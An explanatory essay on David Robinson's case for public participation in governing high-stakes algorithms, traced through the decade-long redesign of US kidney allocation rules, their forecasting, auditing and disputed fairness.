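# David Robinson's case for democratic governance of high-stakes algorithms

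## The argument and the kidney case behind it

David G. Robinson, a lawyer by training who writes on technology policy, argues that software now settles many moral questions about people's lives, and that the people affected should have a say in the answers. In a 2020 talk at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, he asked his audience to remember above all that technology keeps raising new ethical questions and that "technologists need not answer those questions alone." He develops the argument in his book *Voices in the Code* (2022) through one case, the ten-year rewriting of the rules that decide which American patient is offered a dead donor's kidney.

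Robinson co-founded Upturn, a Washington group that works with civil rights organisations on technology. He wrote the book largely as a visiting scientist at Cornell between 2018 and 2021, then joined the faculty of Apple University, Apple's in-house school. He moved to OpenAI in May 2023, according to his profile on The Org, *David Robinson*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he resigned in October 2026 over what he saw as a lack of care about AI's risks.

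In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson starts from the democratic principle that people who must live under a rule ought to have a voice in setting it, with some edge cases such as children and temporary residents. The principle also covers rules written into software. He considers an algorithm "high-stakes" because of its effect on a person, whatever the technology. Software that advises a judge on whether to jail someone before trial qualifies, while software that shapes the sound of a pop song does not. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Voices in the Code*, pretending that moral questions have technical answers leaves experts "holding the moral microphone."

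Robinson argued at Data & Society that outsiders can shape even very complicated systems, because somebody still decides whether a system's choices are acceptable. He said there is "always a whiteboard", and that the job is to get into the room where it hangs. His case depends heavily on this premise, since a say in the rules does little good if nobody can find where they are made.

Robinson learned of the kidney case while teaching "Governing Automated Decisions", a law seminar at Georgetown. The seminar covered one failure after another, such as biased advice, undetected errors, and judges who did not understand the tools in front of them. A couple of students then told him they had found an example of a system governed relatively well. Because Robinson chose the case for its apparent success, it can show, as he claims, that lay people are able to take a meaningful part in designing such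 a system, but not how often the attempt would work.

### Why medicine cannot choose the recipient

Congress set up the national system with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which calls for computers to match organs with patients under "established medical criteria". The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the policy, and a nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the matching in the years Robinson studied. When he spoke in 2020, more than 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and the software was directing roughly 15,000 transplants a year.

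The waiting list for kidney transplants works more like a matching process. Blood type, immune compatibility and distance rule out some candidates, but many who could benefit from the same kidney remain, and only one can have it. The alternative for the rest is dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, and about a fifth of patients die within their first year on it. Should the kidney go to the person who will get the most extra years from it, or should everyone have the same chance? Doctors can estimate the extra years, but medical knowledge can't determine how much those years should count against fairness.

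An earlier dispute shows how easily a medical fact can take the place of a moral judgement. Each kidney carries proteins, called antigens, that may provoke the recipient's immune system, and the first allocation rules gave great weight to matching them. Antigens correlate to some extent with race. The donor pool resembled the general population, while kidney failure was about three times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, so the matching rule tended to work against Black patients. A perfect match makes a very large difference for identical twins, but Robinson told Data & Society that there is much weaker evidence of any benefit from the middling matches most strangers have. He thinks doctors were tempted to rely on matching anyway because it spared them an open ethical choice about who should come first. Over time the rules gave matching less weight.

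### Three proposals, 2004 to 2014

In 2000 the federal government issued the Final Rule, a regulation that required organ allocation to balance efficient use of organs against equitable access. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* recounts that this requirement led to a review of the kidney rules and then more than a decade of discussion.

The existing rules did poorly on both counts. Old patients often received young kidneys that would outlast them, while young patients received worn kidneys and later needed a second transplant. Patients gained priority the longer they waited, and their waiting time started when a doctor put them on the list. This favored patients with good medical care, who got onto the list earlier in their illness.

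The first proposal dominated the debate until about 2009. It took its name from the quantity it would have maximised, life years from transplant, or LYFT, which *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* defines as a difference:

LYFT = expected survival with a transplant − expected survival without one

A candidate who could expect eight more years on dialysis and twenty with a new kidney would have a LYFT of twelve. Robinson says many doctors liked the principle because it values a year of life equally for everyone. But young people have the most years to gain, and so do people with few other illnesses, who were more likely to be white and well off and to have had good care all along. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation*, a European human rights analysis, cites US evidence that ranking patients purely by quality-adjusted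 life expectancy would move African-American patients down the list, because their grafts fail more often. Patients objected, notably at a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, and the committees abandoned the plan.

OPTN floated the second idea, the 20/80 proposal, in 2011. It would have left each person's chance of a transplant roughly the same and changed only which kidney went to whom. The best 20 per cent of kidneys would go to the 20 per cent of candidates with the longest expected survival. The other 80 per cent of kidneys would go first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. The proposal was far easier to explain than LYFT, and it would have recovered much of the wasted benefit. However, Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the government argued it broke the Age Discrimination Act, because a federally funded programme would be using age so explicitly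 to make decisions.

The compromise that followed, the Kidney Allocation System (KAS), has been in force since 4 December 2014. It kept the matching of the best kidneys to the candidates expected to live longest, but dropped the 15-year windows. KAS uses two scores. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) ranks kidneys from 0 to 100 per cent, with lower scores for better kidneys. It draws on ten facts about the donor, according to *Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation*. The Estimated Post Transplant Survival score (EPTS) ranks adult candidates on a similar scale, where a low score means a long expected life. According to *Impact of Comorbidities on the Long-Term Survival Rate of Patients*, candidates with an EPTS of 20 per cent or lower get priority for kidneys with a KDPI of 20 per cent or lower.

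Kidneys fall into four bands, each with its own order of priority, which *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* sets out:

| Sequence | KDPI of the kidney |
|---|---|
| A | 0–20% |
| B | 21–34% |
| C | 35–85% |
| D | 86–100% |

Waiting time is still the main factor in the system, but it is now counted from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joins the list years later. Robinson regards the start of dialysis as a more objective sign of need than the date of a referral, and the change greatly helped people who had joined the list late. In the figures he presents, the gap in transplant rates between racial groups narrowed after 2014. The new rules also improved access for patients with blood type B and for "sensitized" patients, whose immune systems would attack most donors' kidneys. The rules kept the old geographic zones, which OPTN replaced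 only in 2021 with circles of 250 nautical miles, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* describes.

Age did not leave the system along with the 15-year windows. EPTS has four ingredients: age, diabetes, any earlier organ transplant and time on dialysis. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American allocation scores, gives the formula. For a candidate over 25 who is on dialysis, without diabetes or an earlier transplant, it reduces to:

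raw EPTS = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × log(years on dialysis + 1)

Each year of age past 25 therefore lowers a candidate's priority for the best kidneys. Diabetes enters the score through several other terms and weighs heavily. A 30-year-old with diabetes scores about the same as a 48-year-old without it, if neither has started dialysis. The European analysis warns that expected longevity tracks age so closely that a learned allocation rule based on it could exclude elderly people, to a degree that might count as direct discrimination. KAS limits the harm by using longevity matching only for the top fifth of kidneys. Still, part of the difference between the lawful rule and the unlawful one is that age is now an input to a prediction, where fewer people will notice it.

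Nobody got exactly what they wanted. Robinson sees many defects in the system, but he says he fundamentally admires it. He thinks a democracy succeeds when it reaches a tolerable compromise that people can later improve.

### The Seattle committee

He traces the habit of sharing such choices with lay people to Seattle in the early 1960s. Until then, doctors could keep a patient on dialysis for only about a month, because each session used up another place to put a large needle. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, made a Teflon tube that could stay in the arm indefinitely. Kidney failure no longer meant certain death for anyone who could get a machine, but Scribner had only four. His programme could take ten patients, while roughly 100,000 Americans were dying of the disease, according to *The Committee on Life and Death*, an article in The Atlantic.

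Scribner and his colleagues had doctors decide which patients could benefit medically. From the summer of 1961, they left the choice among those patients to a committee of seven lay people. The local medical society picked the members, who included a minister, a banker and a housewife. They learned some basic kidney medicine, but nobody told them how to weigh one life against another.

Life magazine described the committee in 1962, and many readers were appalled. The committee's members favoured male breadwinners with children, and later reporting suggested that they favoured white applicants too. Two scholars complained that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", a line that Proto (2020), a medical magazine, traces to the UCLA Law Review in 1968. Scribner called the arrangement a "fairly reasonable and simple solution to an impossibly difficult problem". The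 committee lasted only a few years. In 1972 Congress removed the need to choose between patients by paying, at great cost, for dialysis for everyone who needed it. The question of whom to treat returned in the early 1980s, when the drug cyclosporine made it possible to transplant kidneys between strangers.

In his Slate essay of August 2022, which the blog post *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022) excerpts at length, Robinson concedes that the Seattle committee was biased but defends it for being "profoundly, even uncomfortably, honest" about the choice and for refusing to pretend that the choice was technical. A reader could accept this defence and still think the committee was a bad way to choose, because it had no clear rules that an applicant could have known or contested. Robinson also credits Seattle with starting a culture of moral humility that shaped the kidney algorithm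 half a century later. That claim is harder to establish, since other dialysis centres at the time rationed by quite different methods, including first come, first served.

### Numbers as an anesthetic

A points system removes the committee's arbitrariness, but it makes it harder to stay candid about the choice being made. Robinson calls quantification a "moral anesthetic". When Alice gets the organ and Bob does not because Alice has more allocation points, a cruel choice comes to feel like arithmetic. In his interview with the Russell Sage Foundation, he says people feel a powerful impulse to find some neutral pretext, and would rather cite a score than openly toss a coin or say that one life is worth more than another.

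Scholars who study the social side of science usually treat this as simply evil, because it hides from a society what its members are doing to one another. Robinson agrees in part. He adds that some choices are "tragic" in the sense used by the legal scholars Calabresi and Bobbitt, meaning that no option lives up to everything people value, yet somebody must act. A number can then help people carry on. In a 2022 talk at Columbia University, published as a transcript in *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix 2023), he compared this with surgery, where a patient wants the surgeon to concentrate on the operation rather than feel the patient's pain.

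Robinson's comparison to anesthesia is a good one, but it doesn't say when the numbness is safe. A surgical patient has usually consented to the anesthetic. An allocation score numbs the people making the choice, while the person passed over feels the result in full. Robinson says there is much left to explore here. The kidney history suggests one possible test, whether people openly debated the moral choice before it was built into a formula. The weight on longevity in KAS would pass, but antigen matching, by Robinson's account, would be less likely to.

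### Four practices and six lessons

Robinson sorts the remedies that experts recommend for high-stakes algorithms into four groups and follows each through the kidney case. Participation gives affected people a say in the rules. Transparency lets them see how the system works, which takes plain language and good charts as well as published formulas. Forecasting means estimating who would gain and lose from a rule before anyone adopts it. Auditing means that someone other than the system's operator later checks how it treats people. For transplants, a separate body called the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients does this. Robinson admits that explaining these systems risks giving power to the experts who choose the words.

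His Columbia talk, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Book Talk* (2022) page dates to 12 December 2022, drew six lessons for other fields:

1. Algorithms shift moral attention. Argument gathers round the formula, and people neglect matters outside it, such as who gets onto the list at all.
2. Participation creates opinions. People change their minds about what is fair as they hear one another out.
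3. Shared understanding needs shared infrastructure. Somebody has to pay for the summaries, graphs and annual reports that let non-experts follow the debate.
4. Deliberation is costly, and its details matter. An open seat at the table is a burden to anyone without the time or money to fill it.
5. Quantification can be a moral anesthetic.
6. Knowledge and participation do not always mean power. A court can settle in days what a committee has left alone for a decade, as happened with geography after a lawsuit in 2017.

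The list grew out of two sets of four takeaways that Robinson offered in 2020, one at Stanford in April and the other at Data & Society. The point about attention appears in both sets. "Debate creates opinion" became the second lesson almost unchanged. The third lesson combines two earlier points, that experts are indispensable and that a trusted analyst gives everyone the same facts to argue from. The sixth expands on his remark at the Stanford seminar, as reported by Stanford HAI, that legal and political authorities set the bounds of public input. The fourth and fifth had no counterpart in the 2020 takeaways, although he had already asked that year which patients would have time to come to a community meeting on a Tuesday evening.

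## Public participation: what it changed and what it missed

The transplant system gives outsiders several formal ways to influence its rules. After Congress passed the 1984 Act, a panel on how the matching should work said a "broadly representative group" should develop the criteria. The network's bylaws partly meet this standard. Transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the algorithm, as Robinson explained at Data & Society. Physicians and surgeons hold half of the 42 seats and other professionals hold the remaining quarter, according to a 2022 letter from the board's president. Molly McCarthy, a patient advocate, quoted the letter in her 2023 testimony to the Senate Finance Committee.

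The network also has to publish proposed changes and take comments on them. UNOS describes this as a twice-yearly forum for patients, donor families, professionals and the general public, and it opens its regional meetings to everyone. These arrangements guarantee a hearing, but patients have a quarter of the votes and still have to persuade some of the doctors to get the result they want.

### Clive Grawe in Dallas

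On 8 February 2007, UNOS held an all-day forum on the kidney rules at an airport hotel in Dallas. About 200 people came, and another 150 joined online or by phone, according to the blog post *Kidney Allocation and Age* (2007). They considered a proposal called LYFT. The organisers' own charts showed that it would sharply cut the share of kidneys going to people over 50.

Clive Grawe, who spoke just after lunch, was the first speaker of the day without a medical degree or a doctorate. He was a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. His own worked just well enough to keep him off dialysis. Grawe, who ran marathons, said that looking after himself for decades had delayed his need for a transplant. Under LYFT, that delay would greatly reduce his chance of getting one, because he would be older when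 he needed it. His daughters had inherited the disease and faced the same prospect.

*Kidney Allocation and Age* offers a decent reply to Grawe, though the post was answering a newspaper columnist who made much the same argument that month. It argued that working kidneys are far better than a transplant, so people who preserve theirs are already rewarded with better health. It also pointed out that older patients could still get older donors' kidneys by waiting. UNOS had calculated that the plan would add 11,457 years of life. Grawe also didn't speak for every older patient, as a 70-year-old with failing kidneys commented under the post that a younger person should go first. Still, good health at 45 is little help to someone who needs a kidney at 60, when the new rules give most kidneys to other people.

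The committees eventually dropped LYFT, and Robinson bases his test of participation on this. He asks whether the system finally adopted something different from what the experts had planned before outsiders became involved. In the discussion that Hendrix transcribed, he said the kidney process passes because the experts "wanted one thing and got something profoundly different". Many of them are still angry.

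The test is good at detecting a sham consultation, which leaves the original plan unchanged, but less good at showing who changed a plan. LYFT dominated the debate for about two years after Dallas, and Robinson credits many patients and advocates besides Grawe. A legal objection from the government then defeated the 20/80 proposal, so lawyers account for some of the difference between what the experts wanted and what they got.

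### Does debate create opinion or reveal it?

Robinson began his research thinking that public opinion already existed and only had to be collected and measured. He came to believe that debate creates it. Once the committees had ruled out pursuing extra life years alone, the range of acceptable policies narrowed, and the debate turned to how much benefit the system could gain without drastically reducing any group's access.

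The opposing view, that preferences are already there to be measured, has a precise form in research on AI. Researchers show people pairs of imaginary patients, ask who should get the kidney, and fit a model to the answers. Often the model is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as years spent waiting, and each w is the importance the respondent gives to that fact. The model predicts that the respondent will choose the patient with the higher score. If this worked well enough, an agency could combine the weights of thousands of people instead of holding ten years of meetings. But it only works if people have these weights before anyone asks about them and the weights don't change afterward.

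Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, examined this assumption by interviewing 20 members of the American public. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing new kidney rules. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between patients in three pairs, explaining their reasoning as they went. Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether something mattered. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then used it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information might change their answer. Others reasoned in ways that a weighted sum represents poorly. One participant gave a patient with two dependent children no more weight than a patient with one, because the suffering would be enormous either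 way.

This supports part of Robinson's claim, since having to give reasons was enough to shift some opinions. It doesn't show that a group will converge, because the participants talked only to an interviewer and most did not change their minds. The researchers had also picked two of the three pairs because people in an earlier study often changed their answers to those pairs. Keswani and colleagues still want to measure preferences, using models fitted to each individual, and they suggest that discussion may give a better picture of what people finally prefer.

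San Francisco's former system for assigning children to public schools shows more of what measurement can miss. Its algorithm used each family's ranked list of schools. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, interviewed parents and found that they put a good deal of effort into their lists and made them partly by asking other parents. Families could also rank only existing schools, so a council of African American parents could not use the lists to ask for the strong programmes they wanted in their own neighbourhoods. In 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system, which had made segregation worse.

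Robertson and Salehi conclude that cities need public deliberation as well as lists. But their evidence gives Robinson reason for caution, because debate can lead to worse opinions as well as better ones, depending largely on who talks to whom. The San Francisco parents also formed their opinions by talking to each other, and well-off white parents persuaded one another to want the same few schools, which tended to have more white, well-off pupils.

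The kidney debate had advantages that few public agencies could count on. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week in a medical setting, so they have plenty of time with the people who treat them. The committees often met in person, and the same people dealt with each other for years. Robinson thinks it is harder to dismiss someone's view face to face.

At Data & Society, Robinson called the outcome "a kind of earned, mutual acquiescence", not a consensus. He said the process wore people down until they would accept an imperfect compromise that they had helped to make. A consensus would have required the losers to agree that they should lose, which is hard to do when losing can mean death. The committees still tried hard to reach agreement, partly because anyone who loses in a committee can take the dispute to a court, Congress or a federal agency.

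It is difficult to tell how much of the acquiescence was earned. People may stop objecting because they have come to see the process as legitimate, or because they are tired. Some of the patients with the most at stake in 2004 would also have died well before 2014.

### Who came, and what it cost

Nobody recruited the public participants systematically. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting because he was active in a group for people with his disease. Another activist got involved because his own kidney specialist sat on the policy committee. Robinson calls the process "very haphazard" and does not offer the outreach as a model. The outreach probably favoured patients who already had good doctors and connections, as the old waiting-time rule had.

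Attending was also expensive. A patient who wanted to speak in Dallas might have to fly across the country, book a hotel and take time off work, possibly between dialysis sessions. Robinson contrasts this with participatory budgeting in Brazil, where residents help decide how to spend public money and organisers have had good results from paying for childcare and food at evening meetings. In the discussion that Hendrix published, Deborah Raji, who studies the auditing of AI systems, added that organisers easily start treating one patient as the representative of all patients. She suggested putting more effort into letting people challenge a system once it is running, because gathering every relevant view beforehand is so hard.

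Some of the people in charge may not have taken public input seriously. Robinson mentioned an email, released during congressional oversight of UNOS, in which its chief executive compared public participation to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall, which pleases the child but changes nothing. Robinson was troubled by the email, but said he would have been more troubled if the experts had got their way on kidney allocation.

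McCarthy, who has had three kidney transplants and was vice chair of the network's Patient Affairs Committee, gives a less forgiving account. She told senators that UNOS "at best, treats patients as props". In a 2022 statement, she and the committee's other leaders said that members had often asked how the network used patients' input and had not received a clear answer. McCarthy was not a neutral witness, since she was campaigning for a bill to break up the UNOS monopoly, and she was describing a later period than the one Robinson studied. But her complaint fits the email and suggests that the success with LYFT did not become routine.

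Public participation can also be slow. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues recommend Robinson's book and agree that participation can expose flaws that developers had not expected. But they call it "no panacea", because the kidney process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place.

The delay is a serious objection, and Robinson's evidence only partly answers it. A faster process might well have adopted LYFT, so some of the delay may have changed the result. But the network also kept a less fair count of waiting time through years of argument about longevity. That is harder to excuse, since in principle it could have changed the count without first settling how much longevity should matter.

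### Who sets the terms

The transplant community described its main choice as between utility (the most total benefit) and equity (an equal chance for everyone). At Columbia, Robinson showed an image that put the two on opposite sides of a scale. J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell professor on the same panel, called the image "incredibly loaded". He argued that whoever defines the moral terms of a debate also steers it. Good definitions help strangers argue about the same thing, but bad ones can silence people whose concerns don't fit.

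The kidney debate partly supports him. "Equity" there mostly meant fairness among people already on the waiting list, especially between the old and the young, so it left out patients whose doctors never referred them. Robinson accepted that whoever frames and analyses the choices has power over the debate, but he thought the public could hardly debate them at all without that work.

He also asked whether a democratic process makes an answer right or is only a good way of finding answers that are right for other reasons. His example was jailing people before trial. A reformer may believe both that the practice should end and that the affected communities should decide, while quietly assuming that those communities will agree. If they don't, the reformer has to choose between ending the practice and accepting the communities' decision.

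Robinson cites surveys in which people, on average, want to give former alcoholics lower priority for liver transplants, even when those patients would benefit more than others. The medical system does not do this. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed would likewise have counted past drinking, smoking or serious crimes against a patient who needed a kidney, while others thought this unfair.

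Robinson left the question open and asked Matias for his view. Matias hoped that democracy would do well on average with the right support, and thought that ethical principles could guide the discussion. The kidney process never treated the public's view as final. Federal law already required medical criteria and forbade age discrimination, so participants chose within limits that others had set. Those limits protect unpopular patients, but they also mean that participation alone cannot account for the result's legitimacy.

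### What the debate left out

The committees spent ten years on how to rank the people on the waiting list and far less on who gets onto it. Robinson gives this as one example of an algorithm drawing attention to its own settings. He explained in an interview with the Russell Sage Foundation that the government grades transplant centres on their patients' results and may shut down a centre that does badly. He heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world". Centres therefore have a reason to turn away someone who has no car for follow-up visits or nobody at home to help them recover.

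McCarthy likewise says that most of the inequity arises before patients join the waiting list. She told the Senate that for years doctors used a measure of kidney function that adjusted for race, which could make Black patients look healthier than they were and delay their listing. The network acted after her committee had pressed it about this for more than a year. Changing the ranking formula could not have helped patients while the measure kept them off the list.

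What happened to patients after the transplant also got little attention. At the time of Robinson's interview, the federal government paid for only three years of the drugs that stop the body from rejecting a new kidney. Some patients could not afford the drugs after that, lost the kidney and went back on the waiting list.

Geography was an even stranger omission, since it was part of the algorithm. Robinson found that the thousands of pages he read barely mentioned the local zones where the rules offered most kidneys first. Median waits in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. Federal law let patients register in several zones, which helped those who could afford to travel.

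People in the system knew about the geographic disparity. According to UNOS's *Policy development* (2023), a federal advisory committee reviewed kidney and liver figures in 2010 and called for an end to allocation by "arbitrary administrative boundaries". In 2012 the network's board declared the disparity unacceptably high and told its organ committees to address it. Two years later, the new kidney rules still kept the zones. Robinson attributes this to a lack of political will, which seems right.

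### Miriam Holman's lawsuit

The push that finally removed the zones began with a lawsuit over lung allocation. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old on life support in a New York hospital, needed a double lung transplant. Lungs donated in Fort Lee, New Jersey, three miles away, would go first to every suitable patient in northern and central New Jersey, including patients less sick than her. Holman sued the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the transplant network.

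Robinson told his 2020 audience that the courts forced the network to drop its zones within days, but The Markup's *How a Group of Health Executives Transformed the Liver Transplant System* (2023) reports that the judge declined to order a general change because the existing rules applied to everyone alike. The department then volunteered to have the policy reviewed, and the judge wrote that promise into an order. Within four days, the network's executive committee voted unanimously to change the lung rules. The network's lung specialists had seen value in the change but were reluctant to recommend it without proper modelling. Holman received a transplant and died of complications in January 2018.

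Emails that came out later suggest that insiders had been waiting for such a chance. The Markup's *In Emails, Contractor Tries To Orchestrate New Federal Transplant Policy* (2024) reports that Alexandra Glazier, a UNOS board member who ran an organ procurement organisation in New England, wrote to a department lawyer that same month. She urged the department to issue a directive on lungs, which were fairly uncontroversial, as a signal about the more controversial issue of livers. Glazier says that board members have a duty to comment on policy and that her opponents cherry-picked the documents. UNOS correctly maintains that the government had wanted the zones gone for decades.

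A committee had spent five years on a compromise over how to share livers, which the board approved in December 2017. The following July, six patients sued for wider sharing, partly funded by a trade group of New York hospitals. On 31 July 2018 the federal agency in charge of transplants told the network to remove the zones from its rules for every organ. The liver committee hurriedly drew up two new options, and in December the board chose the one the committee had not recommended. The Markup found that Alabama had 44 per cent fewer liver transplants in 2021 than before the new rules, while UNOS says that fewer people nationally now die waiting.

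Kidneys came last. The 2018 order covered them, but their zones lasted until 2021, more than three years after Holman sued.

Robinson thinks the zones were indefensible and is glad that they are going, but he is less comfortable with the method used to remove them. A leading law firm took Holman's case for free and taught a judge about transplantation very quickly and from one side. He does not expect such a procedure to produce the wisest results in general. The liver case gives him good reason for doubt, because a committee spent five years on the patient work he admires, and people with better access to power set it aside within months.

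The committees also depend on government support. In a letter of 30 December 2025, the departing chief executive of UNOS (2025) wrote that federal officials had ordered the committees' policy work to pause from that day, or would take it over themselves, until they awarded new contracts.

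## Forecasts, audits and shared analysis

Clive Grawe could object to LYFT in 2007 because the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), the transplant system's outside analyst, had already simulated the proposal and charted how it would affect people his age. Robinson thinks the public debate worked as well as it did largely because people produced such charts, along with plain summaries.

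### How SRTR forecasts a rule

*Increasing Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black and Asian Patients* describes the 2015 version of SRTR's kidney simulator, which forecasts the effects of an allocation rule using the actual waiting list from 2010 and records of the patients and kidneys that arrived. As each kidney arrives, the program ranks the candidates under the rule, simulates whether they accept the offer, and estimates how long the recipient will live. Acceptance and survival are partly random, so the program runs ten times and averages the results. Analysts then run it again with the same patients and kidneys under another rule, so any consistent difference comes from the rule. They can break that difference down by age, race or blood type.

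The Dallas chart showed how LYFT would change each age group's share of kidneys. Patients in their twenties were getting 7 per cent of kidneys and would have got 23 per cent under LYFT, according to the talk that Hendrix transcribed. The share going to people in their fifties would have fallen by about half. People could see what that meant for a man of 54 without understanding survival statistics. Grawe, a traffic engineer, could accept the experts' forecast in full and still argue that the result was unfair, which was much easier for him than disputing the model. Robinson told Data & Society that the committees rejected the proposal because the age forecast was so clear.

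These forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about how people behave. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* points out that SRTR's sister model for livers bases its acceptance rates on years when most livers stayed local, so it predicts that surgeons will be reluctant to accept distant ones. Surgeons might well change their habits under a rule that shares livers more widely. The model also doesn't account for how many organs are available when a patient decides whether to accept one. The kidney simulator uses patients and donors from 2010, who become less typical every year.

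When the developers of another kidney simulator, *simKAP*, compared its output with real data, they got the closest match in almost every scenario by modelling both doctors' decisions and a waiting list that changed over time. A forecast can therefore use the correct ranking formula and still be wrong about who receives a kidney.

It is harder to establish how accurate the official forecasts were. UNOS's *Latest data report shows new policies are working as predicted* cites a 22 per cent rise in kidney transplants, from 4,926 to 6,025, as evidence for the geographic rules of 2021. But that total also depends on how many people donate, so it is weak evidence for a forecast about sharing. A proper test of the 2014 forecasts would compare the share of kidneys SRTR predicted for each group with the share that group received, allowing for changes in the patients and donors. The main evidence on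 the 2014 rules compares patients before and after the change, or one group with another. It can show that a gap narrowed, but not whether SRTR correctly predicted by how much.

### Checking the 2014 rules

SRTR also audits the system after a rule takes effect. In his Russell Sage Foundation interview, Robinson compares this to financial auditing, because the people who check a system should have different incentives from those who run it. SRTR publishes hundreds of pages of analysis a year. It relies on data that hospitals and other network members submit, so errors in those records can affect its analysis despite its independence.

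Later research partly supports Robinson's chart of narrowing racial gaps. *Structural Barriers Underlying Kidney and Liver Transplant Inequity in Hispanic Americans*, a 2026 review, reports that transplant rates rose among Hispanic candidates and that the gap with White candidates narrowed at first. But it also cites an analysis of 290,763 candidates from 2015 to 2023, in which Latino candidates received transplants at a rate 27 per cent lower than comparable White candidates (a hazard ratio of 0.73). The gaps in transplants before dialysis slightly worsened for both Hispanic and Black candidates. According to *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum*, early evidence suggests that two decades of efforts, including the 2014 rules, have not significantly reduced the disparities.

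Part of the disagreement arises because Robinson's chart covers only people already on the waiting list. *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis* examined the earlier step, following 439,455 Black and White adults who started dialysis between 2015 and 2019. Almost equal shares were listed, 20.5 per cent of Black patients and 20.7 per cent of White patients, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, Black patients were 14 per cent less likely to be listed. Racial disparities in listing declined after 2014, according to the study, so the new rules may have done some good there too.

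Breaking the results down can also show who lost out within a group that gained overall. Doctors measure sensitisation by the percentage of donors whose kidneys a patient's immune system would probably attack. *Transition probabilities between changing sensitization levels, waitlist activity status* found that active patients below 80 per cent, or at 95 per cent or above, had a better chance of a transplant in their first year under the new rules, while those between 80 and 89 per cent had a worse chance.

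### Comparing factors that should not matter

UNOS created the access-to-transplant score to compare the influence of things like geography, race and sex on a patient's chances. The score indicates how likely a listed candidate is to receive an organ, as the *European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT) Consensus Statement on Outcome Measures* puts it. In outline, a comparison of this kind takes five steps:

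1. Analysts record who on the waiting list received a transplant and how long it took.
2. They fit a statistical model that estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the transplant rate when the others stay the same.
3. They add up these effects to give each patient a score.
4. They let one characteristic vary as it does among real patients, hold the rest constant, and measure how widely the scores spread.
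5. They repeat this for each characteristic and compare the spreads.

In an invented example, half the patients live in a zone where the transplant rate is double that of the other half, and half have a degree, which raises the rate by 10 per cent. On the logarithmic scale such models commonly use, the standard deviation is about 0.35 for the zone and 0.05 for the degree, so geography would matter about seven times as much as education. In the real chart that Robinson showed in 2020, the donation zone had the largest bar.

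Robinson rightly calls this kind of analysis "very loaded", because somebody has to decide which factors shouldn't matter. His chart included age, although the 2014 rules deliberately use it to match the best kidneys.

### Why disclosure was not enough

Robinson once had more faith in open data. At Columbia, he admitted he had argued earlier in his career that publishing the data behind policies would bring more people into the process and lead to wiser, more legitimate answers.

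The kidney system publishes its formulas and a huge amount of data, but it is still very hard to understand. Robinson says somebody could read the five single-spaced pages of rules and still have little idea where the kidneys go. He needed to talk to the people involved before he began to understand the process.

Robinson therefore wants the data turned into charts and plain language once, with everyone sharing the cost. He also points out that a system making many decisions can spread the cost widely. In an invented example, good forecasts, audits and summaries cost $3 million a year, or $200 per transplant for 15,000 transplants. A county using software to decide 300 cases a year would pay $10,000 a case for the same work. Separate analyses would also be wasteful. If 20 patient groups each spent $500,000 studying the kidney rules, they would spend $10 million in total, and most could never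 raise their $500,000.

Robinson concedes that the analyst has power. That power grows when everyone relies on the same analysis, and a mistake then affects everyone at once. As a safeguard, he would keep the underlying data open so that outsiders can repeat the work or argue that the analysts have asked the wrong question. Academics did challenge SRTR's modellers on some points. He also thinks the analyst has an ethical duty, something like a trustee's, to be fair to every side. He saw some of this in the kidney debate, when data scientists pointed out that an apparently technical decision was a moral one that more people should help make.

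Open data is the stronger of these protections, because outsiders can use it even when the analyst is careless or biased. But it mostly helps outsiders with statistical training, which brings back some of the inequality that shared analysis was supposed to remove. Everyone else has to rely on the analyst's duty of fairness, which is hard to enforce when the analyst never thinks to draw a particular chart.

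Matias suggested at Columbia that the hidden expertise in the kidney story might belong to the organisers who brought people together and helped them understand each other. Robinson strongly agreed, and said the historical record contained little about their work because people don't value it in the same way.

### Raji's alternative

Deborah Raji drew on research on hiring software when she suggested letting people challenge a system already in use. In that field, she said, attention has shifted from participation in design to audits and questions from outsiders. At a minimum, people should know that an algorithm was used in a decision about them. They also need enough information to contest the decision, and groups need a way to object to a feature that affects all of them. These objections must have consequences. Raji was not sure this was the right approach, but offered it to balance the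 hope of getting a system perfect the first time.

Her proposal makes better use of what patients know. They are experts on how a formula affects their lives, even if they have little to say about which variables belong in it.

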